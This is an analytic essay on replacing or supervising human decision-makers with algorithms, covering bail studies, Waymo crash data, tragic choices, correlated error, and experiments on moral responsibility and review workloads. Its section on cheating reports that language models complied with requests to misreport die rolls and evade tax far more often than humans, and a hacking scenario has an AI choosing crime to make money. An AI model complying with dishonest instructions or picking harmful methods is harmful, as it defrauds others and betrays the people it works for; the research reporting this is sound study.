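The economist Sendhil Mullainathan describes a justice system in which different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and the same judge varies from day to day. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites studies of asylum cases that found extreme differences between judges even though courts had assigned the cases at random. Some judges also seem to commit the gambler's fallacy, becoming more likely to refuse after a run of approvals, as if the run had to end. Judges setting bail say that they weigh many factors, but in one experiment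 a rule using only two factors best predicted what three quarters of them did. The ICO wants a person to consider each case, but judges may consider cases less fully than they believe.

A program that applies fixed rules gives the same answer to the same file every time. That removes noise, but any bias in the rules remains.

### Empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks that empathy, which defenders of human decision-makers might count as an advantage, often makes decisions worse. In *Against Empathy* (2016), he objects to empathy in the narrow sense of feeling what you think another person feels. He compares it to a spotlight because it lights up one person and leaves the rest in the dark. We find it easier to empathise with people we like, resemble or are close to, and we can't empathise with a thousand people at once.

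One of his examples is an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson. Participants heard about a girl with a fatal illness who was waiting for a treatment that would make her more comfortable. They could move her up the list, ahead of children who needed the treatment more or had waited longer. Participants whom Batson had asked to imagine her feelings were much more likely to move her up.

The agency's reviewers could easily do something similar. They may give the benefit of the doubt to a claimant who is articulate and friendly on the telephone but not to one who shouts or needs an interpreter, though none of this affects whether the claimant owes money.

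Bloom still recommends compassion, guided by reasoning, and a matching program has neither. His argument is also about how to distribute help among many people, so it has little bearing on how to respond to one person already harmed. The agency could accept everything he says about deciding who owes money and still want someone to phone the woman afterwards.

### Judges, algorithms and bail

The best-known evidence that an algorithm could improve on judges comes from bail decisions. After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the person can go home until the trial. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on past cases from New York City to predict what defendants would do if released. They could compare the judges' decisions with these predictions because the law told the judges to consider only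 the risk that a defendant would flee or be arrested again.

The comparison is difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if they had been free. Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this by using the fact that cases reached judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar people. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The algorithm can pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. Because the records show how all 90 behaved, researchers can then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, Kleinberg and colleagues had to try different assumptions about what they would have done.

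In a simulation of bail decisions, an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing crime, while also reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they released high-risk people accused of minor offences and jailed low-risk people accused of serious ones. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, rather than only the next riskiest defendants.

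Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' own decisions, and it did better at reducing crime than the judges did. It could only have learned what judges generally do, so its advantage presumably came from leaving out their day-to-day variation. This is what one would expect if noise is a large part of the problem.

These results come from 2018 simulations, and New York did not replace its judges with the algorithm. Using the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, Ashesh Rambachan later estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. He found that an algorithm clearly improved on judges in the cases where they made these mistakes, but that the effect of replacing every decision was ambiguous and depended on how one weighs crime against jail.

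### When judges override the algorithm

In practice, courts give judges an algorithm's recommendation, which they can reject. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges often rejected the recommendations. A judge might override the algorithm just because she prefers to release more people, so the researchers compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate.

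In a study of 62 judges, 90 per cent did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct before trial by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges would have done better by deciding at random. The 10 per cent who beat the algorithm, only about six people, did so in both accuracy and fairness.

Both groups used the information in the algorithm's file in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges reported giving more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a violent offence while on release. So Bloom seems to be right about most of these judges,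 but a few did better by paying attention to a defendant's circumstances. An agency could learn from this, though it would first have to find out which of its staff make better decisions.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced results less favourable to automation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data from 1,891 cases, randomly assigned to whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history. Seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following its recommendations automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have behaved well anyway. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge, although the model dated from 2024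 or earlier.

These two findings conflict less than they seem to. In the cases where the judge had no score, the tool would have imposed cash bail on about 36 per cent of defendants, while the judge did so for about 25 per cent. The tool had been set to be more cautious than the judge, which largely explains its extra errors. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by comparing judges and the algorithm at equal release rates. An algorithm can therefore rank people by risk better than a judge and still make worse decisions if officials set the threshold badly.

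The complaint in Virginia was that judges ignored risk scores too often when sentencing. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, which found that judges there used the scores less over time and that the state did not get the improvement in public safety it had expected. Judges were lenient to young defendants with high scores. Some of this leniency may not have been a mistake, since a judge may think a 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend but less to blame. Other overrides are harder to defend. *Man and Machine* reports that overrides in Virginia led to longer sentences for Black defendants, and according to *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), judges in Kentucky were more likely to reject a low-risk score when the defendant was Black.

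### Waymo's crashes

Driving is a clearer test than bail, since a crash is easy to recognise and hardly anyone wants one. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has analysed the 271.3 million driverless miles its cars had covered by the end of June 2026. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports that the cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 841. This implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the reduction was 95 per cent.

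Waymo produced these figures itself, and they depend on its estimate of what human drivers would have done. It based the estimate on police reports and raised the human injury figures by 32 per cent, because drivers don't report every crash. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, has checked an earlier period independently. It found that Waymo's injury-crash rate was 81 per cent lower than that of human drivers over about 50 million miles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Austin was the exception, with slightly more crashes overall than human drivers, but the sample was small.

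The comparison still somewhat favors the cars. Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and that Waymo's cars spent more time on slow streets. A sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard. But people share the road with all kinds of drivers, so the average is the right comparison for judging whether the cars make them safer.

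Driving is about the strongest case for removing the human. Nobody injured in a crash would be consoled to learn that the driver was human, except perhaps by having someone to blame. There is also no dispute about what counts as a mistake, and nobody has a right to have a driver consider their personal circumstances. A benefits decision is like driving in some ways, because the claimant either owes the money or doesn't, but a prison sentence is much less like it.

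### Handing over tragic choices

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some of the best decisions to give to machines are ones with no correct answer. He calls a choice tragic when moral obligations conflict and whoever chooses must sacrifice one of them. His main example is a doctor early in the Covid-19 pandemic with too few ventilators. Even if she makes a defensible choice, she still has an obligation to the patient she didn't save. Following Bernard Williams, Danaher compares this to a conflict between desires, in which you may go on wanting the thing you didn't choose. Beliefs are different, because you drop a belief about a date, for example, once you learn it was wrong.

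Danaher thinks people cope with such choices in three ways. They may convince themselves that nothing was lost, which requires self-deception. They may take full responsibility, which can bring years of guilt and unfair blame from others. Or they may delegate the choice, as two farmers do when they ask an arbitrator to divide a field. Delegation usually just moves the burden to someone else. Social media companies, for instance, pay moderators to look at horrific material so that the rest of us don't have to, and the moderators suffer for it. A machine doesn't suffer, so Danaher thinks that delegating to one can remove part of the burden. This works only if we don't then look for a human to blame, which means accepting a responsibility gap.

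He limits the argument to tragic choices and to reliable systems that take account of the conflicting values. He also worries that people who delegate too often will lose the ability to make moral decisions. He answers the objection that a lottery would do just as well by arguing that a lottery suits choosing between two equal patients, but not dividing a health budget among hundreds of competing uses.

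The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci raises a more serious objection. If a hospital's managers would be responsible for dividing up the budget themselves, he asks, why should they be any less responsible when they choose a machine to do it? Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the resulting choice is painful, and that people shouldn't be blamed for tragic choices in the first place. The second reply is plausible, but it weakens the case for the machine. If the doctor doesn't deserve blame, we could stop blaming her and let her go on choosing. The machine would then only spare her the guilt. That may matter a lot to an exhausted doctor, but the patient's family would lose the one person who could tell them what making the choice was like.

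Another difficulty for Danaher is that programmers must often spell out trade-offs that human decision-makers leave vague, so using a machine can make a tragic choice more obvious. He answers that designers can make a system deliberately opaque about how it weighs things. That might be kind to the doctor, but it would be hard to defend in a public agency, which owes people reasons. It would also help officials avoid blame for ordinary choices by calling them tragic. Danaher wants a public discussion beforehand of whether a choice really is tragic, and an insurance fund to compensate people if the machine does unexpected harm.

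The woman's notice doesn't qualify, because she doesn't owe the money. The manager's choice of how many false notices to accept in return for recovered money comes closer to qualifying, but a machine can't make that decision unless someone tells it how much a false notice matters.

### The "Awful Human Argument"

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi use the term "Awful Human Argument" for the reasoning that machines should make decisions because people make them badly. They accept that people are often biased, inconsistent and impulsive, but argue that this doesn't show machines are fit to decide. In their view, machines do a different job that favours whatever is easy to quantify, rather than the same job with fewer mistakes.

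Solove and Matsumi's best example is sentencing. Whether a defendant committed the crime has a correct answer, but how long the sentence should be depends on what punishment is for. An algorithm that predicts reoffending may draw attention away from how much reoffending should count. What happens to someone in prison also affects what they do afterwards, so the prediction isn't independent of the sentence. Solove and Matsumi also agree with the philosopher Martha Nussbaum that emotions can be a way of noticing what matters, so a decision made without emotion may miss something.

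Evidence that judges are noisy does not show that any particular algorithm is good. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six bail tools that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The tools predict better than chance, but not by a great deal. An algorithm's faults also don't show that people are fit to decide. The only way to settle the question is to compare people and algorithms on the same decision, as the bail studies and the crash figures do.

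Solove and Matsumi wrote in a 2024 essay that machines could not weigh conflicting values, but language models can now do so at length and often sensibly. This doesn't settle whether they should make the final decision on how much punishment is enough, which is Solove and Matsumi's main concern about sentencing.

One unusual argument in favour of human inconsistency is that it can limit the harm caused by bias. A biased person harms only the people whose cases they decide, while a biased algorithm harms everyone with the characteristics it is biased against, every time. If bias varies between people, someone treated unfairly by one decision-maker may get a fair hearing from the next.

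### Five lenders and one system

Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of sound applicants, and their mistakes are independent. If 100,000 sound applicants each apply to all five, the chance that all five refuse the same applicant is 0.1⁵, so on average this happens to one person. The lenders then replace their staff with one shared system that wrongly refuses only 5 per cent. The system gives each applicant the same answer at every lender, so all five refuse the same 5,000 people, or 1 in 20.

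| | Five separate lenders, 10% error | One shared system, 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals in total | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| People refused at least once | about 41,000 | 5,000 |
| People refused by all five | 1 | 5,000 |

The shared system halves the number of errors, and far fewer people get a wrongful refusal. But it leaves 5,000 people with no loan, where separate lenders left one, because the lenders all wrongly refuse the same people. Computer scientists call this correlated error. Whether it is worse depends on how the harm grows with each refusal. For someone buying a house, one refusal wastes an afternoon but five may mean losing the house, so the shared system is probably worse despite making fewer mistakes.

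The example exaggerates the contrast, because human lenders read the same credit files and so their mistakes are not independent. If 1 per cent of creditworthy applicants had a fault in their file that led every lender to reject them, separate lenders would shut out about 1,000 people. The shared system would still shut out five times as many.

Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor, think that a single arbitrary refusal usually does the applicant no wrong. A lender who uses a silly criterion is bad at making money, but she doesn't owe it to applicants to be good at it. The moral problem begins when the same criterion shuts someone out of a large part of an important field, such as lending or employment. Exclusion on that scale needs a justification, and an arbitrary criterion has none. Even the fact that a criterion helps lenders make money may not be reason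 enough.

Creel and Hellman want to break up the uniformity of automated decisions rather than hunt for every arbitrary criterion. Having several companies sell competing systems may not be enough, because companies that train on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. Developers can often build several models that are about equally accurate but make mistakes about different people, so Creel and Hellman suggest that a lender could pick one at random for each application. If five lenders each did this with the same five models, a creditworthy applicant whom only one model rejects would have a 1 in 3,125 chance of being rejected by all five lenders. The lenders would lose little or no accuracy. If this is feasible, correlated error is a good objection to everyone using the same system, but not to automating the decisions.

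This kind of chance is harder to add at the benefits agency, because the woman can't take her file to another agency. If the program runs every year, it will find the same merged record and bill her each time, whereas a careless caseworker might have been replaced by a careful one. An appeal won't help if it sends her file back through the same program. But a repeated error also leaves a pattern, as the missing identifying numbers did, and a programmer can correct it for everybody at once, which no one could do for a thousand separate slips by ten tired reviewers.

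## Whether automation makes people feel and act less responsibly

A programmer can correct the merged records only if somebody at the agency notices the pattern and thinks it is their job to report it. Critics since Weizenbaum have worried that automation makes this less likely, because people who work through a machine become detached from those it affects. Psychological research gives good reasons to expect this detachment, but most of that research did not involve computers. The experiments that do involve machines are mostly recent, and their results seem at first to conflict. In some, people behave worse when a machine acts for them, while in others they accept more of the blame when working beside a machine than beside a colleague.

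### How concern might fade

The reviewer who opens the woman's file sees a name, a date of birth, some sums of money and a flag, but he doesn't see her open the letter. The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman, trying to explain how ordinary officials could take part in the Holocaust, argued that cruelty gets easier with distance. Few people can bring themselves to hurt someone they are touching, but it is much easier to hurt someone they can't see or hear. Business ethicists call this effect moral distance, and some of them think AI increases it by replacing face-to-face meetings and by turning each person's work into a small step in a long procedure.

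Large numbers may dull concern too. In *If I Look at the Mass I Will Never Act*, Slovic (2007) tried to explain why decent people do so little about genocide. Most people will go to great lengths for a single victim whose trouble they know about, but they often become indifferent to someone who is "one of many". Slovic calls this psychic numbing. He concluded that we can't rely on our feelings to stop mass murder and need laws and institutions that force a response. An agency could apply similar reasoning on a smaller scale. If a reviewer feels less for the fifth person he wrongly bills today than he did for the first, the fifth person's protection shouldn't depend on how he feels. The agency could decide beforehand how many successful appeals will stop the billing run.

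A reviewer can also talk himself out of concern. The psychologist Albert Bandura thought that people normally hold back from doing harm because they would condemn themselves for it, but can switch this self-condemnation off. *Selective Moral Disengagement* (Bandura, 2002) explains that they can present the act as honourable, play down their own part in it or the harm it does, or dehumanise and blame the victims. Staff at the agency could easily do all of these. They could tell themselves that they are protecting public money, that the woman can always appeal, and that most people on the list are cheats. They could also say that the system picked her, the reviewer only approved it, and the manager never saw her file.

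People can make these excuses without a computer, although having one makes it easier to say "the system picked her". Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues studied the excuses empirically in *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (1996), but without automation. Moral disengagement differs from moral distance, in which an official doesn't fully grasp what he is doing to someone. A disengaged official has persuaded himself that what he is doing is acceptable. Showing officials what a false debt does to a household might help those who are morally distant, but probably not those who think claimants are cheats.

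The engineer Mary Cummings applied these ideas to interface design in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006). She argued that an interface can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves ethically from their actions, which makes it easier to use Bandura's excuses. She was thinking mainly of weapons. Operators could fire missiles from over a thousand miles away, and one military planning tool offered help through a picture of a cheerful dog. Her civilian example was APACHE, a system that hospitals use to judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it only as an aid, but Cummings feared that overworked staff who had found it reliable would let it decide, and would then say that the computer had turned off the life support. She didn't give a case where this had happened.

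Cummings's evidence for the effect of distance came from Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which a scientist told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. She reports that 70 per cent refused when they could see the victim, but only 35 per cent when the victim was somewhere else. This is strong evidence that distance matters, but Milgram's participants also had an authority telling them to continue, and no computer stood between them and the victim. She based her claim that people shift responsibility onto computers on interviews with 29 male computer science students, many of whom held computers at least partly responsible for errors.

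Another suggestion is that a machine's output looks neutral, so people who accept it don't feel they have taken a side. There is little direct evidence for this. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), Venerina, Koch and colleagues gave 165 people moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some heard six other people, secretly working for the researchers, agree on an answer that most participants would normally reject. Others heard a synthetic voice, which they took to be an AI, give the same answer. The voice swayed people about as much as the human group did when it added a sentence or two of ethical reasoning, but less when it gave only the answer. If apparent neutrality persuaded people, one would expect the answer alone to sway them more. But the researchers measured only whether people went along with the answer, and someone can do that while still feeling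 responsible for it.

Most of these links are therefore inferences from other settings. Psychologists have tested whether distance from a victim changes behaviour, but in a laboratory without computers. Slovic wrote about people who hear of distant deaths, not officials who cause some of the harm themselves. Psychologists have also found that people feel less responsible for a task when they share it, but Cummings pointed out that it was unclear whether the same happens when they share it through a computer. Nobody in any of this research processed thousands of records, and even the newer experiments with machines involve about ten decisions per person. Handling a hundred files a day for a year could plausibly dull a reviewer's concern, but these studies don't show that it does.

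### Cheating with a dial

The best evidence that automation changes people's behaviour comes from research on dishonesty. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a task that psychologists have run hundreds of times. Participants privately saw the results of ten die rolls and reported them, earning one cent per point reported. Honest reporting would earn about 35 cents on average, and always reporting a six would earn 60. The researchers randomly divided 597 people into four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three had to instruct a machine to report for them, each in a different way.

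| Who reported | What the participant did | Stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A machine following rules | Chose what it should report for each of the six possible results | about 75% |
| A machine learning from examples | Picked an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest set of examples | about 50% |
| A machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

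According to the researchers, people want the money but don't want to see themselves as cheats. Someone writing rules has to tell the machine to report a six when the die shows a one, which is hard to describe as anything but lying. Someone turning a dial towards profit can get false reports without explicitly asking for them. Participants could hardly claim not to know what would happen, because when the researchers asked a separate group to predict what a machine would do after learning from each set of examples, the most common answers were right.

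In a second experiment, with 801 people, those who could use a machine were also free to report the rolls themselves. About half used the machine, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first experiment. The researchers had expected the vaguer methods to attract more people, but the share using the machine was about the same for all three. Many people used a way to cheat without admitting it when they had one, but they apparently didn't seek it out.

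It is less clear that the machine itself was the problem. Participants who wrote explicit rules cheated more than those who reported their own rolls, which the researchers hadn't expected, but perhaps they would have done the same with a human assistant. Köbis and colleagues tested this more directly by asking 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and the researchers found no evidence that they asked for more of it from the machine. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release about the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, says that AI creates "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions". The press release also mentions some evidence, from this task and a tax evasion game combined,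 that people had worse intentions towards machines than towards people. Overall, the vagueness of the instruction seems to matter much more than whether a machine receives it.

When the instructions asked for full cheating in the die-roll task, 93 per cent of the machine assistants complied, but only 42 per cent of the human assistants did, even though complying would have earned the people a bonus. In the tax game, the figures were 61 and 26 per cent. The machines were older language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current systems. The best remedy was to add a sentence to each request forbidding the machine to misreport die rolls, but somebody has to write a new sentence for every task.

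A manager who wants something improper done normally needs staff to do it, and some of them will refuse. If he replaces them with software that doesn't refuse, the organisation may behave worse even though nobody in it has become less conscientious.

The stakes in these experiments were small, and in the die-roll task nobody but the researchers lost money. Participants who set the dial slightly short of full accuracy presumably counted as partial cheats, which would make the 15 per cent look worse than it is. But the main results held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported rolls instead. The agency manager who ordered the original program approved a rule that bills anyone whose name and birth date match a debtor's. He could read that rule and see whom it might hurt, but if he told a learning system to recover as much money as possible, he would never have to look at such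 a rule. He wouldn't keep the money, so he would have less reason to cheat than the participants did, though a recovery target might tempt him.

### One option or several

*Don't blame me* measured how responsible people felt for decisions made with a simulated AI, in a task that gave them no reason to cheat. Each of 274 participants watched ten short videos from a delivery drone. Thirty seconds into each flight something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Ten seconds later the video stopped, six possible actions appeared, and the participant had seven seconds to choose. Depending on the group, the AI left all six actions available or greyed out the least suitable, leaving four, two or one. Participants could also reject every action, but did so in under two per cent of cases. In the last flight every action led to a crash, so that all participants had experienced one before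 they rated their moral responsibility on a scale from one to seven.

People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and those three groups didn't differ significantly from one another. Safety followed the same pattern. People with one action made better and faster decisions, but narrowing the choice from six actions to two brought no detectable improvement. In this experiment, then, the AI improved safety only when it left people no choice. The researchers ask whether the law should require human oversight in such cases at all.

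People also felt more responsible when they appeared to have a choice. Nobody could have prevented the last crash, but people with six possible actions felt more responsible for it than people with one, presumably because they thought they might have chosen better. If the result carries over, a reviewer with one button to approve and one to reject will feel about as responsible as someone with many more options, even if he has no time to find out which button is right. The researchers warn that this may tempt designers to offer "pseudo-choices."

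The experiment has limits. The participants were not experienced overseers, the flights were simulated, and no one could get hurt. The AI was also unusually good, since it always removed the worst options. If an agency's program hid the option to reject, it would sometimes hide the correct choice.

### Taking the blame beside a machine

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that people held a person more responsible for a mistake when their teammate was an AI than when it was another person. They ran four experiments with 1,801 participants, who read about a team that handled loan applications at a bank. The team was either two people or a person and an AI system. Something had gone wrong, such as discrimination against applicants, and an internal investigation had found the team responsible without identifying which member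 was at fault. Participants then divided the responsibility between the two members on a slider from 0 to 100.

In the first experiment, people who imagined themselves in the team gave themselves 48 points when they worked with an AI and 41 when they worked with a colleague. In the third, the figures were 59 and 48. In the fourth, participants gave themselves 56 points with an AI and 45 with a colleague, and they gave someone called Jo 64 and 55. They judged themselves more leniently than they judged Jo, but working with an AI raised the human's share by about the same amount in both cases. The second experiment found similar gaps whether the team had falsified clients' finances or merely mixed up file numbers.

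In these numbers, 50 means an equal split. In the first experiment, people working with a human colleague took less than half of the blame, while people working with an AI took roughly half, and their answers varied more. In the later experiments, participants gave the human clearly more than half. But the slider divided responsibility between two parties, so each point taken from the AI went to the human. Someone who thought it silly to blame software could express this only by blaming the person. Participants may therefore have given the human more responsibility because there was nobody else to blame, not because they felt guiltier working with an AI.

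Nyilasy and colleagues also tested explanations for this effect. In the second experiment, participants rated the human as much freer to act than the AI, and this accounted for a little under half of the effect on responsibility. Participants' beliefs about whether the AI could make plans or tell right from wrong did not explain the effect, and neither did the idea that AI threatens people's sense of their own worth. The researchers didn't register their predictions in advance, but the effect appeared in all four experiments, so it is unlikely to be a fluke.

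They find the result both reassuring and dangerous. If people assume that the human in the pair is responsible, a company may blame a loan officer for faults in a model that she couldn't inspect. The agency's reviewer could be blamed in the same way after the false notices come to light, and he might even blame himself.

### When other people do the judging

People could detach themselves from their decisions more easily if others accepted "the computer told me to" as an excuse. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) tested whether others do, with real money at stake, in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* Some participants chose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while 40 went to a charity. Some of them first read advice from either a person or GPT-4 recommending one of the options. Then 633 other people, a representative sample of Americans,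 decided how much to punish them. Each had 70 points and could spend up to 20, and each point spent took three points from the person who had made the choice.

On average, the judges spent 5.4 points punishing someone who had chosen selfishly without advice. They spent 4.3 if the person had followed selfish advice and 6.1 if the person had ignored advice to be generous. Following selfish advice was therefore a partial excuse, which reduced the punishment by about a fifth. The source of the advice made no difference, as judges spent 4.33 points when the selfish advice came from the AI and 4.35 when it came from a human. The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of much more than a third of a point.

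Judges also divided responsibility between the person and the adviser. For selfish choices that followed the advice, they assigned about 38 per cent to a human adviser and 36 per cent to the AI. They therefore held people who followed an AI slightly more responsible, in line with the loan experiments, but didn't pay more to punish them. The two-point difference may have been too small to affect what they spent. Leib and colleagues also note that the judges could punish only the decision-maker, so they may have ignored the adviser when setting the punishment.

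In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) studied cases where the AI makes more of the choices, rather than only advising a person. Participants read about a user whose AI system hacked into bank accounts, and rated from 0 to 100 how much blame the user and the AI each deserved. When the user told the AI to make money by hacking, the user got 87 and the AI 47. When the user told it only to make money and the AI chose to hack, the user got 50 and the AI 74. The ratings hardly changed when the AI also chose the goal.

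Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. A human who was told only to make money and decided to hack got a blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for an AI that did the same. A human who hacked on an AI's explicit orders got 87, compared with 47 for an AI that followed the same orders from a human. People seem to think that a human can refuse an order and that a machine mostly can't.

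Adding other parties to the story reduced the user's blame, even though the user's conduct stayed the same. When the story included a developer who had skipped the safety tests, participants blamed the user less, while their view of the AI barely changed. When the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, blame for a user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28. Participants rated each party separately, so blaming one more did not require blaming another less. This is a small experimental version of the problem of many hands.

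### Before the harm and after it

These experiments tested people at different moments. The die-roll participants were deciding in private whether to do something wrong that would benefit them. The loan participants learned that the harm had already happened and that an investigation had traced it to their team. The same manager could set a vague recovery target without much thought and accept the blame when auditors arrive a year later. So accepting responsibility afterwards is weak evidence that people took care beforehand.

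Perceived freedom to choose explains much of the remaining disagreement. In the loan scenarios, the AI seemed to have little freedom, and people held the human more responsible. In the hacking scenarios, the AI got more of the blame once it had chosen the crime itself. The drone overseers felt less responsible when they had only one action available. In each case, people assigned responsibility to whoever seemed to have made the choice. If this pattern holds, people should hold the human less responsible as AI systems choose more of their own methods. The loan experiments described an assistant that helps process applications, and people might judge an AI agent that runs the whole debt programme differently.

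Together, the die-roll and hacking results raise the worry that vague instructions protect people from both guilt and blame. People cheated most on the die rolls when they could set a goal and leave the method to the machine, and in the hacking experiments a user who did that got much less blame than one who spelled out the method. The cases differ, though, because the user in the hacking story had asked for something innocent, while many of the people who turned the dial to profit probably knew they were asking the machine to cheat. People judging them might be harsher if they knew this, but in real organisations it is often hard to prove what someone knew when they set a target.

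The agency could deal with this by requiring whoever sets the target to write down what they expect the system to do to people. Before the launch, the manager would have to state that he expected 200 or 1,000 false notices, the kind of explicit statement that die-roll participants were more reluctant to make. He might still go ahead, but he would find it harder to see the false notices as something the machine had done.

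### What people say about imaginary mistakes

The loan and hacking experiments used short written scenarios, so participants' answers had no consequences for them. A real loan officer who says "I am responsible" may lose her job, and her employer's lawyers may have told her to say nothing. Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what people say about responsibility, and don't know whether the same people would report an error, accept a penalty, apologise or pay compensation. The punishment experiment used real money, but the sums were small. The discount for following selfish advice was worth about 13 pence to the person who received it.

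Even sincere statements of responsibility may not change what people do. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who distinguished being liable for damage or open to punishment from having a sense of responsibility, which means thinking ahead about how one's actions may affect other people. The article's researchers had surveyed people about driving a car with an automated system. Respondents generally said they accepted responsibility for the car, but the more they trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay aware enough of the road to take over in an emergency. Feeling in control had no significant effect on whether they intended to take over. These findings are also self-reported, but they show that someone can accept responsibility in principle without being ready to exercise it.

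Scenarios are still good evidence of whom the public is likely to blame after a scandal, because the public also judges strangers from a short account. They are much weaker evidence about the reviewer during routine work, when nothing has visibly gone wrong and nobody has asked him who is responsible. The experiments measured felt responsibility, honesty and blame, but barely measured attention to or concern for the people affected, which are the other parts of ethical detachment.

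A benefits agency could fill some of this gap itself. It could randomly assign reviewers 20 or 100 files a day, and show some in each group a short statement from the person whose file they are checking. It could compare how often reviewers call a claimant, report a suspicious pattern or ask what happened to someone they had billed. If those with 100 files did these things less often per file, the cause could be detachment or lack of time. To tell these apart, the agency would have to give some reviewers more files but the same time per file.

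## Whether human reviewers can catch a machine's errors

Oversight keeps people responsible only if they can change what happens, because it makes little sense to blame a reviewer for a notice they had no real chance of stopping. It therefore matters how many mistakes reviewers catch and how many correct notices they cancel. An experiment that gave some reviewers 20 files a day and others 100 could count how many false notices each group stopped.

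### A hundred files a day

A reviewer who checks 100 files in an eight-hour day has 4.8 minutes for each. Suppose that an agency's reviewers, working at this pace, check 20,000 automated debt notices, of which 1,000 are false, and cancel 40 per cent of the false notices and 2 per cent of the correct ones. They stop 400 false notices and let 600 go out. They also cancel 380 correct notices, nearly half of all the notices they cancel, so the agency fails to collect 380 real debts.

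The program alone made 1,000 mistakes, and the program and the reviewers together made 980. A reviewer who approved every file without opening it would be right 95 per cent of the time, and these reviewers were right 95.1 per cent of the time. A manager who judged them by accuracy could hardly tell the conscientious from the idle. The reviewers still did some good, because they spared 400 people a false demand, which usually does more harm than an uncollected debt.

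The table compares this with other ways of running the review. All the rates are invented, but they show how much the arrangement matters.

| What the agency does | False notices sent | Correct notices cancelled | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends all 20,000 notices without review | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Reviews every file for 4.8 minutes (reviewers catch 40%, wrongly cancel 2%) | 600 | 380 | 980 |
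| Reviews every file for 9.6 minutes (reviewers catch 60%, wrongly cancel 1%) | 400 | 190 | 590 |
| Reviews only the 2,000 files without an identifying number, for 48 minutes each (reviewers catch 90%, wrongly cancel 1%) | 280 | 12 | 292 |

Doubling the time per file means forty working days instead of twenty. Reviewing only the doubtful files takes twenty days and leaves far fewer mistakes, though nobody looked at 200 of the 280 remaining false notices.

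Review can also become harmful as the program improves. Suppose the supplier fixes most of the faults, so that only 200 of the 20,000 notices are false, and the reviewers still spend 4.8 minutes on each file and make errors at the same rates. They stop 80 false notices, let 120 go out and cancel 396 correct ones. That makes 516 mistakes, compared with 200 without review. Each reviewer now sees about one false notice a day. In a week he stops two of them and cancels about ten correct notices, without finding out which were which.

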